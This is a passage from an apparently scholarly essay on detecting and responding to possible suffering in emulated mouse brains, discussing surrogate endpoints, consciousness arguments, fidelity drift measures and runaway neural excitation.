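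According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers had enrolled 2,309 survivors of heart attacks by March 1989. The patients had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Each first tried the drugs under observation. A drug suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients entered the main experiment, which randomly assigned each to a drug or a placebo.

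Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded to a drug as doctors had hoped. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The trial continued with moricizine, which also increased the risk of death.

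Much of the excess came from heart rhythm problems. Thirty-three patients on the drugs had a fatal arrhythmia or a non-fatal cardiac arrest, compared with nine on placebo. The drugs suppressed the mild irregular beats that doctors were counting but apparently caused much more dangerous ones.

Cholesterol has a more mixed record. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Cholesterol was a misleading surrogate for the earlier treatments but not for simvastatin, which fits the warning that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments.

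An emulation team could make the CAST mistake if it tried to suppress its warning signs. Suppose it responds to bursts in the simulated hippocampus by strengthening inhibition throughout the brain. This stops the bursts but may also weaken the circuits for escape and vocalisation. The virtual mouse might then show no distress, even though whatever was distressing it continues. Similarly, a drug that paralyses the muscles during surgery can stop a patient from moving without relieving any pain.

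A pause avoids this problem because it stops the entire computation, including any harmful process that the sign misses. A sign that only triggers a pause therefore needs prognosis but not capture. A team also needs capture if it wants to correct the problem and continue the experiment, or to use burst counts to choose the gentler of two experiments.

### Which conditions an emulation could meet

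If the team takes a full seizure as the true endpoint, it can check all three conditions. It can run the emulation many times from one checkpoint, with and without a simulated drug, and record the bursts and seizures. It can then see whether the drug changes the risk of a seizure among runs with the same pattern of bursts.

An emulation would be better than a clinical trial for this purpose. A patient in a trial takes either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees what the other would have done to the same person at the same time. The reporting checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* explains that principal stratification, a later approach to validating surrogates, depends on comparing those two outcomes. Statisticians normally have to estimate that comparison from groups of different people, but an emulation team could start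 two copies from the same state, with the same random inputs, and give the drug to only one.

Very little of this works if the true endpoint is suffering. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions that researchers often check when they apply these ideas to real trials: the treatment improves the clinical endpoint, the treatment improves the surrogate, the two endpoints are correlated, and the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate.

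An emulation team can check that a drug changes the sign, but everything else on that list requires a record of which runs involved suffering. In the notation above, the team knows S and x but has no values of λ, however many times it runs the emulation.

### Halting removes the evidence

Even a visible outcome becomes hard to study once people act on the predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. When doctors prevent the fall with fluids and hydrocortisone, the prediction counts as a mistake. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, and hospital staff may stop trusting a model that is preventing harm.

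A prediction model is well calibrated if the risks it gives match how often the outcome occurs. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is "useless for decision-making", because patients' outcomes have not changed. A halting rule whose record of correct predictions stayed the same after it came into use would be suspicious for the same reason.

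Balcarcel and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, trials in which only some hospitals or units use the model. An emulation team could similarly let a random tenth of its runs continue past the alarm. But if a mouse emulation might suffer, the team would be deliberately continuing the runs that the rule is supposed to stop.

Researchers who grow brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue made from stem cells, face a similar dilemma. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, considers two policies. Researchers could try to create a conscious organoid, to learn where the threshold lies and stay below it afterwards. Or they could carry on with medical research, accept the risk that some organoids will suffer, and not write a stopping rule into the protocol. He defends the second policy because he thinks the benefits to patients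 outweigh the risk, but he concedes that others may weigh them differently.

Another weakness of the first policy is that it works only if researchers can recognise consciousness once they have created it, which McKeown grants for the sake of argument. If they can't, they risk causing suffering and still don't find the threshold. The evidence has to come from outside the organoid or the emulation, perhaps from experiments on animals or from an argument that connects emulations with brains whose experiences people already know something about.

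### Access, Monitor, Prevent

In 2022 the philosophers Saad and Bradley proposed an argument of this kind as part of a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent. Under this strategy, developers may create an advanced digital system only if they can know what its experiences would be like. They must then monitor its internal states and prevent those that mark suffering.

For access, a system has to pass a functional connectedness test. It passes if a series of small changes could lead from a normally functioning human to that system while preserving, at every stage, fine-grained functional organisation, which is the pattern of internal causes and effects that determines what the brain can do. Each change may replace no more than a tenth of the system. The laws of nature must allow the series, but nobody needs to carry it out.

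The test is based on an argument that Saad and Bradley adapt from the philosopher David Chalmers. In this thought experiment, scientists replace the neurons of a woman looking at a red apple, one by one, with silicon chips that do the same job. If the finished silicon brain would see the apple as green, the colour must change at some stage of the replacement, and the scientists could make her experience flip between red and green by switching back and forth across that stage. But because the chips do the same job as the neurons, she would go on saying that she sees a red apple and that nothing is unusual. Chalmers calls these flipping experiences "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience).

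The argument runs as follows:

1. A digital system is functionally connected with a normally functioning human.
2. The digital system is itself a normally functioning cognitive system.
3. If its experiences were very different from the human's, some change along the series would greatly alter the subject's experience without the subject noticing.
4. So if its experiences were very different, a normally functioning system could have dancing qualia.
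5. It is implausible that a normally functioning system could have them.
6. So it is implausible that the digital system's experiences are very different from the human's.
7. So if the digital system is conscious, its experiences are probably similar to the human's.

Premise 3 depends on the size of the steps. If the series had a million stages, a large difference might build up through changes too small to notice. With steps of up to a tenth, the series needs only about ten, so at least one should make a substantial difference.

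The argument depends most on premise 5. Saad and Bradley argue that if rational beings could have equally functional counterparts who overlooked huge changes in their own experience, it would be a lucky coincidence that evolution produced the rational ones. A critic can reply that the woman's failure to report the change is no evidence against it, because the thought experiment stipulates what she reports. Anyone who already doubts that experience depends on function will not find her silence very strange. The argument probably does more to reassure people who share its starting intuition than to persuade others.

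The conclusion is also conditional, so it leaves open whether the digital system is conscious. This barely weakens a prevention strategy, since an unconscious system can't suffer. But it means that a marker of suffering shows only what the system would feel if it were conscious.

Saad and Bradley's markers for the monitoring stage include reports, other behaviour, and any neural signature of suffering that cognitive science has found or will find. To prevent suffering, developers could shield the system from harmful stimuli or change how it processes them. They could not simply remove its "pain center", because no function-preserving series would then connect it with a normal human. Leaving the pain systems out of a model, as Sandberg suggests, would therefore put the emulation outside the argument's scope, although Saad and Bradley discuss looser versions of the argument that might cover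 it.

### A faulty mouse instead of a perfect human

The argument suits a perfect emulation of a healthy human, but the first emulation to raise a serious question of suffering may well be an imperfect one of a mouse.

Saad and Bradley start with humans because people know something about human experience from their own case. They leave other animals for future work, and they see no point in applying the test to a human whose experiences are inaccessible. For a mouse, we could at best conclude that the emulation, if conscious, feels roughly what a living mouse feels in the same state. That would be useful, but researchers would still have to find out what the living mouse feels.

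Premise 5 is also weaker for mice, because a mouse can't describe its experiences and it's unclear what it would mean to call a mouse irrational for overlooking a change in them. The premise still has some force, though. If it would be a strange coincidence for human experience to be unrelated to what human brains do, the same is presumably true of mice.

The imperfections are a bigger problem, because a program that gives every neuron the same electrical properties, as the fly model does, does not preserve the fine-grained organisation of a fly's brain. Saad and Bradley consider requiring only a coarser match, but they leave open how coarse it can be before the argument fails. They also point out that building the series to check the match would mean creating the systems whose creation is in question, so the check would have to be theoretical.

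An emulation that drifts away from its reference animals may no longer preserve their functional organisation, so the argument may stop applying just when the drift alarm goes off. Seizures are different because a faithful emulation should have them in conditions that would give a real mouse seizures, so a function-preserving series could still connect the two. But premise 2 requires normal functioning, and neither would be functioning normally during a seizure. Saad and Bradley discuss extending the test to some humans who don't function normally, provided that their experiences remain accessible.

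### Carrying a sign over from living animals

Scientists who study animal welfare can't observe how an animal feels either. *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare* (Browning, 2023) distinguishes causal indicators from effect indicators. Causal indicators are conditions that change how an animal feels, such as a shortage of water. Effect indicators are the animal's responses, such as the level of cortisol in its blood.

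Browning's method begins with a plausible assumption, such as that hunger makes an animal feel worse. Researchers vary the animal's access to food and see whether its cortisol changes too. If it does, this supports cortisol as an indicator, but only if the assumption is right. They therefore repeat the test with other assumptions, perhaps about a drug that should change the animal's mood. If cortisol responds as expected each time, it becomes less likely that the assumptions are all wrong in ways that happen to give the same result. Researchers can then use cortisol to test other indicators. Browning says welfare scientists often skip the repetition. They expose animals to something presumably stressful, measure the effects, and treat those effects as signs of stress from then on.

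An emulation team could extend this method, although the extension is an inference from animal research and not an established procedure. To avoid adding to any animal's suffering, the team would study mice that already have electrodes recording their brain activity and are due for surgery in an experiment that an ethics committee has approved. It would look for a pattern of brain activity that appears after the operation, then check whether the pattern is stronger in mice that grimace or guard the wound, and whether it fades after each scheduled dose of painkiller and returns as the dose wears off.

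Some painkillers also make animals drowsy or restless, so a pattern that disappears after a painkiller may not be a sign of pain. The team would want evidence that the pattern remains under a sedative with no effect on pain, and that a local anaesthetic at the wound removes it while the mouse stays alert. If the approved experiment doesn't include these drugs, the team may have to look for records from experiments that did.

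It would then give the emulated mouse the corresponding stimulus and look for the same pattern. A simulated painkiller should weaken the pattern at a comparable dose. The emulation therefore needs working opioid receptors, which a minimal brain emulation can lack. Each step relies on an assumption:

| Step | What the team has to assume |
| --- | --- |
| Find a pattern in mice after surgery | The pattern reflects suffering rather than inflammation, handling or the anaesthetic |
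| Compare it with behaviour | Grimacing and guarding reflect what the mouse feels and are not just reflexes |
| Compare it with the response to painkillers | The drug relieves suffering, and does not merely change movement or brain activity |
| Find the pattern in the emulation | It has the same causes as in the mouse, and does not come from a badly chosen parameter |
| Treat it as a marker of suffering there | An emulated brain in this state feels what the mouse feels |

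At best, this gives the team a marker of suffering already under way. To get an early sign, the team must also find something that comes before the marker. It can test that sign with ordinary statistics, by counting how often the marker follows and measuring how long it takes. A sign that predicts the marker after surgery might not predict it in cases of fear or seizures, just as blood pressure doesn't predict the benefit of every heart drug.

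An argument that depends on many assumptions can also fail because of a single doubtful one. Suppose, for illustration, that the five assumptions in the table are independent, and that the first four each have a 90% chance of being true and the last has a 20% chance. The chance that all five are true is then about 13%. If better animal experiments raised each of the first four to 99%, that chance would increase only to about 19%. Browning's repeated tests are valuable because they rely on different assumptions, but no test on living mice provides evidence about the last assumption.

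That assumption has the same form as the capture condition, with the kind of brain in place of the treatment:

λ(t; S, living mouse) = λ(t; S, emulated mouse)

If a mouse and its emulation have the same pattern of activity, they run the same risk of suffering. The dancing qualia argument offers some support for this, but only if the emulation is conscious.

### If only living brains can suffer

On several views of consciousness, the right-hand side of that equation is zero for any emulation on an ordinary computer. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects within a system, especially to how far the whole has causal powers that its separate parts lack. The theory applies this test to the hardware, not the program, and its supporters argue that conventional digital computers have almost none of this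 integration, whatever software they run. A machine whose physical parts were connected like neurons might have more.

The philosopher John Searle made a simpler objection. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to produce a mind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has suggested that consciousness may depend on being alive and on the processes by which an organism sustains itself. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes a related argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than its supporters expect, probably below the level of whole neurons.

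If software can't suffer, every alarm from a digital sign is false, and no amount of work on living mice can make the sign more accurate. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that their argument, with some adjustments, counts against integrated information theory, which they are inclined to reject for other reasons too. But a supporter of the theory has a good reply. Replacing each neuron with a chip keeps the brain's physical connections, whereas running a program on a conventional processor does not, so a convincing story about chips may not show much about software.

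Advocates of precaution reply that nobody knows which of these views is right. Chomanski summarises a worry shared by Thomas Metzinger and John Basl that researchers might accidentally create suffering on an enormous scale and be unable to stop it because they don't recognise it. Metzinger wants a ban on research into artificial consciousness, while Basl favours milder measures. A humane endpoint is also fairly mild, and it fits Sandberg's principle of treating an emulated animal like the original.

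Animal evidence can still help a team rank which signs to watch, which precaution alone can't do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if emulations can suffer, one sign would indicate suffering 40% of the time and another 10% of the time. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that emulations can suffer would lower those figures to 4% and 1%, and a stronger sceptic would lower them further, but both people should prefer the first sign. The exception is a sign that is itself evidence about whether the emulation is conscious, as drift may be.

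Precaution does not always favour halting. If a team abandons an emulation and repeats the experiment on living mice, it may cause suffering that the emulation would not have, since almost everyone accepts that mice can suffer. A pause carries less of this risk than a termination, because the team can still finish the experiment on the emulation if the alarm turns out to be false.

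## Drift away from the living brain

During a run, an emulated mouse's brain activity may start out like that of living mice and gradually become unlike anything seen in a living mouse. This growing departure is called fidelity drift. A team measures it by comparing the emulation with its reference animals, the living mice whose recordings define normal activity. Drift is the easiest of the three candidate signs to define because the team doesn't have to know which brain activity amounts to suffering, but it may be the hardest to interpret.

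Drift is a mismatch with the living brain that grows over time. If the emulated hippocampus fires 20% too fast in the first minute and still fires 20% too fast six hours later, the emulation is inaccurate but it isn't drifting. Learning doesn't count as drift either, because a living mouse's brain also changes as the mouse explores a new cage, and an emulation that stayed the same would be less faithful than one that changed. The fair comparison is with living mice that have spent the same number of hours in the same kind of cage.

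### Where drift comes from

Small errors in a model's parameters can have large effects. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) studied the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity marks the direction the fly is facing, even in the dark. They trained models of this circuit, based on the wiring of four flies, to remember a heading. After 40 time steps, the models were wrong by 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. When they made every connection 1% stronger or weaker, the error grew to between 10 and 28 degrees.

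The models are this fragile because the patch of activity has to recreate itself almost perfectly at every step. If each step preserved only 99% of it, about two-thirds would remain after 40 steps. A whole brain may be less delicate than a trained model of some 400 neurons. Training with added noise made the models less sensitive to altered connections, but also less precise before any alteration. A living fly's compass also drifts gradually in the dark, so drift doesn't prove that a model is faulty.

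A wrong parameter can also go unnoticed for hours. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings of ongoing activity often fit more than one set of parameters. Two versions of an emulated mouse might both match the recordings but respond differently to something absent from them, such as an unfamiliar smell.

Numerical error arises because a simulation moves through time in steps. Shorter steps are usually more accurate but need more computing. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that steps that are too long can make neurons fire together artificially. A team that uses long steps to save money could mistake this firing for the start of a seizure.

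Plasticity rules change the strength of synapses in response to activity, and they can push that strength out of range. Under a simple rule, two neurons that fire together strengthen their connection, which makes them fire together more often and strengthens the connection further. Living brains have other processes that restrain this growth. An emulation that includes the rule but not the restraints might strengthen a synapse by, say, 1% an hour. The synapse would be only 6% stronger after six hours, but twice as strong after about three days.

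The simulated body can cause drift even if the brain model is accurate. If a virtual leg sends the wrong position signal, the brain model corrects an error that didn't happen, the body moves oddly, and the next signals are even less like anything a mouse would feel. Results can also depend more on the body than on the brain. *From Connection Loss to Collision* (2026) tested a damaged fly model in a simulated body. A fly that only walked made contact within 0.8 seconds, which the paper attributes to the simulated body's speeds.

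Linssen and Koene note that modellers can easily run versions with different time steps or numerical precision and compare them. A team could extend this idea to the other causes by restarting from a checkpoint and changing one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | What to change in the rerun |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong parameter | Try other values that fit the recordings equally well |
| Numerical error | Halve the time step |
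| Plasticity | Hold the strength of every synapse fixed |
| Body or environment | Replace the virtual body's signals with ones based on recordings from living mice |

If the departure disappears, the team has probably found the cause. However, holding the synapses constant also prevents learning, so that rerun can't distinguish a faulty learning rule from a healthy one. If the emulation was suffering, each rerun may also make it suffer again. A team should therefore rerun the shortest stretch it can, and only the affected circuit if possible.

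### Why a perfect copy fires at different moments

The most obvious test of an emulation is to check whether each neuron fires at the same moments as its counterpart in the living mouse. But even two copies of the same emulation can fail this test. In many networks, a small difference between two copies grows exponentially:

e(t) = e₀ exp(λt)

Here e₀ is the difference at the start, as a fraction of the largest possible difference, t is the time in seconds, and λ is the rate of growth. Suppose rounding makes the copies differ initially by one part in a trillion (10⁻¹²), and λ is an illustrative 10 per second. The difference reaches 1 when t = ln(10¹²)/10, or about 2.8 seconds, so the copies diverge completely by then even though nothing is wrong with either. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller would delay this by only 0.7 seconds.

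Living brains amplify small differences too. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers and found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to add a few spikes to single neurons in awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other neurons they were watching fired more, and fewer than 1% fired less.

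Models allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can repeat a run and change only one thing. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes two runs of a 3.5-million-neuron model with the same parameters and random numbers. The researchers added a single spike to one run, and within 50 milliseconds the runs differed in every area of the model.

The equation doesn't fit every network. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2010) found that arbitrarily small errors grew exponentially in networks of theta neurons, which model how a spike begins. *Reservoirs of Stability* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2011) found that tiny errors died out in networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the type in the fly model. But removing a single spike made the runs separate at a rate, λ, of about 0.9 times the number of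 inputs per neuron times the firing rate. With 1,000 inputs and ten spikes a second, λ is about 9,000 per second. These were random networks of inhibitory neurons, so the rate in an emulated brain could be very different. Still, a rounding error in a leaky integrate-and-fire network may be harmless until it adds or removes a spike.

This also affects experiments that give a drug to one of two identical copies. Their spikes could soon differ throughout the brain even if the drug's only direct effect were one extra spike. A team therefore needs many pairs to learn whether the drug changes anything important, such as how often seizures occur.

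London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because exact timing is too noisy. If so, an emulation can lose the exact timing of most spikes and still do what the original brain does.

### What a team can compare instead

Modellers already avoid spike-by-spike comparison when they check one program against another. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* explains that two implementations of the same model can legitimately produce different spikes because of the number format, the compiler or the choice of random numbers. It compares statistical features of the activity instead. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* uses the distributions of three:

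- The firing rate is the number of spikes divided by the time.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps between a neuron's spikes, divided by the average gap. It is zero for a neuron that fires like a metronome and about one for a neuron that fires at random.
- The pairwise correlation measures how far two neurons tend to fire more, or less, at the same times.

A team needs all three because a neuron can keep its usual firing rate while its pattern changes. Five spikes in a second give the same rate whether they are evenly spaced or come in a quick burst, but only the burst looks like an early sign of trouble.

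The comparison is fair only if the team treats data from the emulation and the living brain alike. *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* recommends using the same analysis methods for both, and matching the data when the recordings come from only a few electrodes. An emulation reveals every neuron, including the silent ones that an electrode tends to miss. Counting those silent neurons would make the emulated brain seem too quiet.

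The team could also compare responses to standard stimuli, such as the average response to a click played several hundred times to the living mice and to the emulation. Even exact timing is sometimes useful. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) finds that cells in a strongly chaotic network that receives a changing input can alternate between periods of precise, repeatable firing and less reliable periods.

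Linssen and Koene propose a much broader set of tests, designed for emulated humans. Their tests of network activity include the measures above, plus synchrony, repeating spike patterns and the complexity of responses to stimuli. Their behavioural tests cover mazes, memory, language, attention, manual dexterity and personal memories. In one memory test, the person sees a figure and must pick it out after a delay. Some of the behavioural tests would suit a mouse, which can learn a maze or remember an object.

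They define fidelity as how closely the emulation matches the original, so a higher test score isn't always better. An emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They also suggest running the first tests right after the upload, before life as an emulation changes the person. For a mouse, those early results would give the team a baseline for separating initial errors from later drift.

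Linssen and Koene report no results from running these proposed tests on an emulation. They say there is no agreement on which tests are necessary or what scores would be adequate, and that even a comprehensive set couldn't prove an emulation faithful. As with the Eon fly, a virtual body can also hide the brain's errors from behavioural tests.

### A normal band and a departure score

To decide how much difference between an emulation and a living mouse is too much, a team needs to know how much living mice differ from one another and how much each mouse varies from day to day. Suppose the team records ten mice for an hour on each of six days and splits the recordings into five-minute windows. All numbers in this example are invented. The average firing rate is 5.0 spikes a second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average walking speed is 10 centimetres a second, with a standard deviation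 of 2. Neurons fire faster when the mice walk faster, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.8.

In one window, the emulated neurons fire 5.75 times a second and the virtual mouse walks at 7 centimetres a second. The firing rate is 1.5 standard deviations above average (z₁ = 1.5) and the speed is 1.5 below (z₂ = −1.5). Neither is unusual on its own, but the combination is, because living mice with faster firing usually walk faster. A standard statistical measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, takes this into account:

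D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The emulation's score is 22.5. If the virtual mouse had instead walked 1.5 standard deviations faster than average, the score would have been only 2.5. When two measures follow a joint bell curve, 99% of normal windows score below about 9.2, so the team could use that score as the edge of its normal band.

A rise in the score from 2.5 in the first hour to 22.5 in the sixth would suggest drift, but a score of 22.5 alone would not, because the emulation may have been that inaccurate from the start. The team also has to expect false alarms, because a six-hour run has 72 windows. If the windows were independent, a healthy mouse would leave the 99% band at least once in about half of such runs. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* (Farrell and Toyoizumi, 2026) describes brain activity as a path that usually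 stays within a region of likely states but sometimes leaves it without any outside disturbance. A departure that lasts for many windows is therefore stronger evidence of drift than a brief one.

The 720 windows of recordings also come from only ten mice, so the band may be too narrow for other healthy mice. The team can check by leaving out each mouse in turn and scoring it against the other nine. If the left-out mice often score above 9.2, the band needs to be wider.

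Researchers have made a similar comparison for the human cortex model. They measured which areas tended to be active together in 19 people, and found an average correlation of 0.63 between one person's pattern and another's. A model can't reasonably be expected to exceed that. This one reached 0.47 at best. The researchers preferred settings that matched most of the other measures better, but with those settings it reached only 0.33. A single overall score would have hidden this trade-off.

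An emulation that matches the living brain early in a run may not match it later. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* mentions an earlier model of the macaque cortex that sometimes switched to a state of high activity after a long run.

### The recordings that are missing

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers use recordings first to set a model's parameters and then to check the finished model. A team that uses the same recordings for both will overestimate how accurate its emulation is, so it has to reserve some for the check, though very little recorded data is currently available to reserve.

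Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and roughly half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, the limit is about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain. The imaging methods used for these large recordings often take only 1 to 30 readings a second, too slow to catch every spike. Electrodes are fast enough but record a few thousand neurons at most.

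Recordings also last only minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still, so a team would have hardly any data on how brain activity changes over six hours in a mouse that is free to walk around. Without that data, the team can't tell slow drift from the normal effects of tiredness, hunger or the time of day.

Datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare, so most emulations will be compared with a different animal from the one mapped. This makes a mismatch harder to interpret, because it could come from normal variation between individuals or from a mistake in the wiring diagram. Yad and Nabila compared two wiring diagrams of a single fly's compass that differed only in the method used to detect synapses. The two diagrams were 78 to 83% as far apart as those of the two most similar flies.

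Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They recommend testing an emulation's behaviour in a body and its responses to controlled disturbances, as well as its predictions of brain activity. They expect recordings of single cells in larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. A drift alarm for a mouse emulation would have to work with a small sample of neurons and even less information about brain chemistry.

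### How well drift could predict suffering

Drift could be harmful. Linssen and Koene suggest that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it, and that cheaper emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature. They offer no data for this, but it's easy to imagine how it might happen. In a healthy mouse, certain circuits suppress fear once the danger has passed. If drift weakened those circuits but left the fear circuits intact, the emulated mouse could stay afraid.

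But measuring drift would miss some of the clearest cases of suffering. An accurate emulation of an injured mouse should reproduce what happens in a living one, including whatever makes the injury painful. If the reference group includes injured mice, the emulation's score will stay in the normal range and the alarm won't go off. If the group includes only comfortable mice, pain may set off the alarm, but so may play, mating or an unfamiliar smell. A low score is no evidence that an emulation is comfortable unless the team knows that the mice it resembles were comfortable.

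Nobody can test drift against recorded cases of suffering in emulations, but it's still a useful check on what the team knows. Before the run, the team could argue that the emulation was probably all right because its brain activity was like that of healthy mice in a comfortable cage, which don't usually suffer. That argument fails once the activity is no longer like theirs.

### Is not knowing a reason to pause?

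A drift alarm gives an emulation team reason to pause even without new evidence of suffering. Similarly, an anaesthetist whose monitor fails during an operation has no new evidence that the patient is in pain, but she was relying on the monitor to know that the patient was all right. She asks the surgeon to wait, if it's safe, while she checks it. Pausing an emulation is probably safer than pausing surgery because nothing happens in a stopped computation.

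Drift matters for an emulation detailed enough that the team was relying on the comparison with living animals to justify the run. This answers the objection that the argument would rule out almost everything, including today's fly models, which few people think researchers should all pause. Those models don't closely match the activity of living flies, but drift doesn't weaken the case for running them because that case depends on how much they leave out, not on a close match with a comfortable fly.

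A better objection is that drift may remove the capacity to suffer. Suffering presumably depends on organised activity across many circuits, and there are far more ways for a brain to be disorganised than organised. Random changes to a sad piece of music would eventually turn it into noise, and are unlikely to make it sadder. On this view, an emulation that has drifted far is probably less able to suffer than one that hasn't. Sandberg's remark that a model with unrealistic electrical activity would not be close to the animal supports this view.

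Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much the capacity has declined. The seizure example started with invented figures of a 20% chance of experience and a 5% chance of suffering if there is experience. The 5% was low because the emulation resembled comfortable mice. If losing that resemblance raises it to 30%, the total risk of suffering rises unless the chance of experience falls below about 3%, a sixfold drop.

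A sixfold drop is believable if the emulated brain has gone silent or produces only noise, but much less believable when the score has just left the normal band, since most of the brain's organisation is probably still intact. People and animals with damaged brains can suffer, and a slightly damaged emulation might too. So the reply is weakest early in the drift, when a well-designed alarm would go off. A team could test the reply by checking whether the emulation still responds in an organised way to a harmless stimulus such as a soft click.

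If the emulation has drifted so far that it can no longer suffer, it has probably also stopped being a good model of a mouse, so pausing it would lose little of the original experiment. The main exception is a study in which the drift affects only circuits unrelated to the research question. A study that disturbs the brain on purpose, for example with a drug, needs reference animals given the same drug, because otherwise the drug's intended effects would set off the alarm.

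Loss of knowledge therefore seems enough to justify a pause, but only if the team uses the pause to find out what went wrong. The team can start with checks that don't require running the emulation, such as searching the saved state for synapses stronger than any found in living mice, or the logs for impossible signals from the virtual body. If those checks find nothing, the team has to decide whether a short rerun is worth the risk of repeating whatever the emulation went through.

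## Runaway excitation

Runaway excitation is self-amplifying neural activity that inhibition no longer contains. It occurs in epileptic seizures, when neurons excite one another faster than inhibition can quieten them, and an emulated brain could develop it too. Its causes are better understood than those of drift, and people who have had seizures can describe what they felt.

### How a brain model tips over

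An excitatory neuron makes the neurons it connects to more likely to fire, and an inhibitory neuron makes them less likely to. Most neurons in the cortex are excitatory. In a healthy brain they also excite the inhibitory ones, so extra excitation brings extra inhibition and activity settles down.

The balance is fragile because it is a small difference between two larger quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each spike causes five more but also sets off inhibition that prevents 4.02. Each spike then produces a net 0.98 new spikes, slightly fewer than one, so activity dies away. If inhibition becomes 1% weaker, it prevents only 3.98 spikes. Each spike then produces a net 1.02, and activity grows.

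A modeller can easily make an error of 1%. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy, the usual way of mapping a connectome, reveals little about which transmitter a neuron releases or which receptors and ion channels it has. The modeller has to infer the strength of many synapses, and sometimes whether they excite or inhibit. Labelling an inhibitory cell as excitatory both removes inhibition from the model and adds excitation. Leaving inhibitory cells out of the reconstruction has a similar effect.

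Living brains correct many such imbalances through homeostasis. Over hours or days, a neuron that fires too much weakens its excitatory synapses or becomes harder to excite. A model without homeostasis keeps any error it starts with.

### The branching ratio

The net figure in the example is called the branching ratio, m, which is the average number of spikes that one spike triggers in the next time step. If A(t) is the number of spikes in step t, and h is the average number that arrive from outside the network, then:

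expected A(t+1) = m·A(t) + h

Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections, with m as the number of people whom each patient infects.

Each step lasts 4 milliseconds, roughly the time a spike takes to affect the next neuron. At m = 0.98, a disturbance shrinks by 2% in each step. It falls to about 37% of its original size in one time constant, which is −4/ln(0.98), or about 200 milliseconds. At m = 1.02, activity doubles every ln(2)/ln(1.02) = 35 steps, or 140 milliseconds. If nothing stopped it, activity would be about 140 times as high after one second.

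| m | Spikes that one spike leads to in total, counting itself | What happens to a disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.72 | about 4 | Fades with a time constant of 12 ms |
| 0.963 | 27 | Fades with a time constant of 106 ms |
| 0.98 | 50 | Fades with a time constant of 198 ms |
| 0.998 | 500 | Fades with a time constant of 2 seconds |
| 1.02 | No limit | Doubles every 140 ms |

London and colleagues found that one extra spike produces about 28 more. This is compatible with an m below one if inhibition cancels most of those spikes, because m measures what remains after excitation and inhibition offset each other.

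The equation also shows how quickly a faulty learning rule could cause runaway excitation. If every connection strengthened by 1% an hour and m rose in proportion, a network that started with m at 0.98 would pass 1 after about two hours. If only the excitatory connections strengthened, m would probably pass 1 much sooner.

### How close healthy brains come to instability

Most recordings capture only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain area, which makes m hard to measure. A recorded spike may trigger spikes in unrecorded cells, so activity seems to die out faster than it does. Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, simulated a network whose true m was 0.9. The usual method compares the number of spikes in each step with the number in the step before. It gave 0.31 when they sampled 10% of the neurons and 0.05 when they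 sampled 1%, which made a network fairly close to instability look as if its neurons fired independently.

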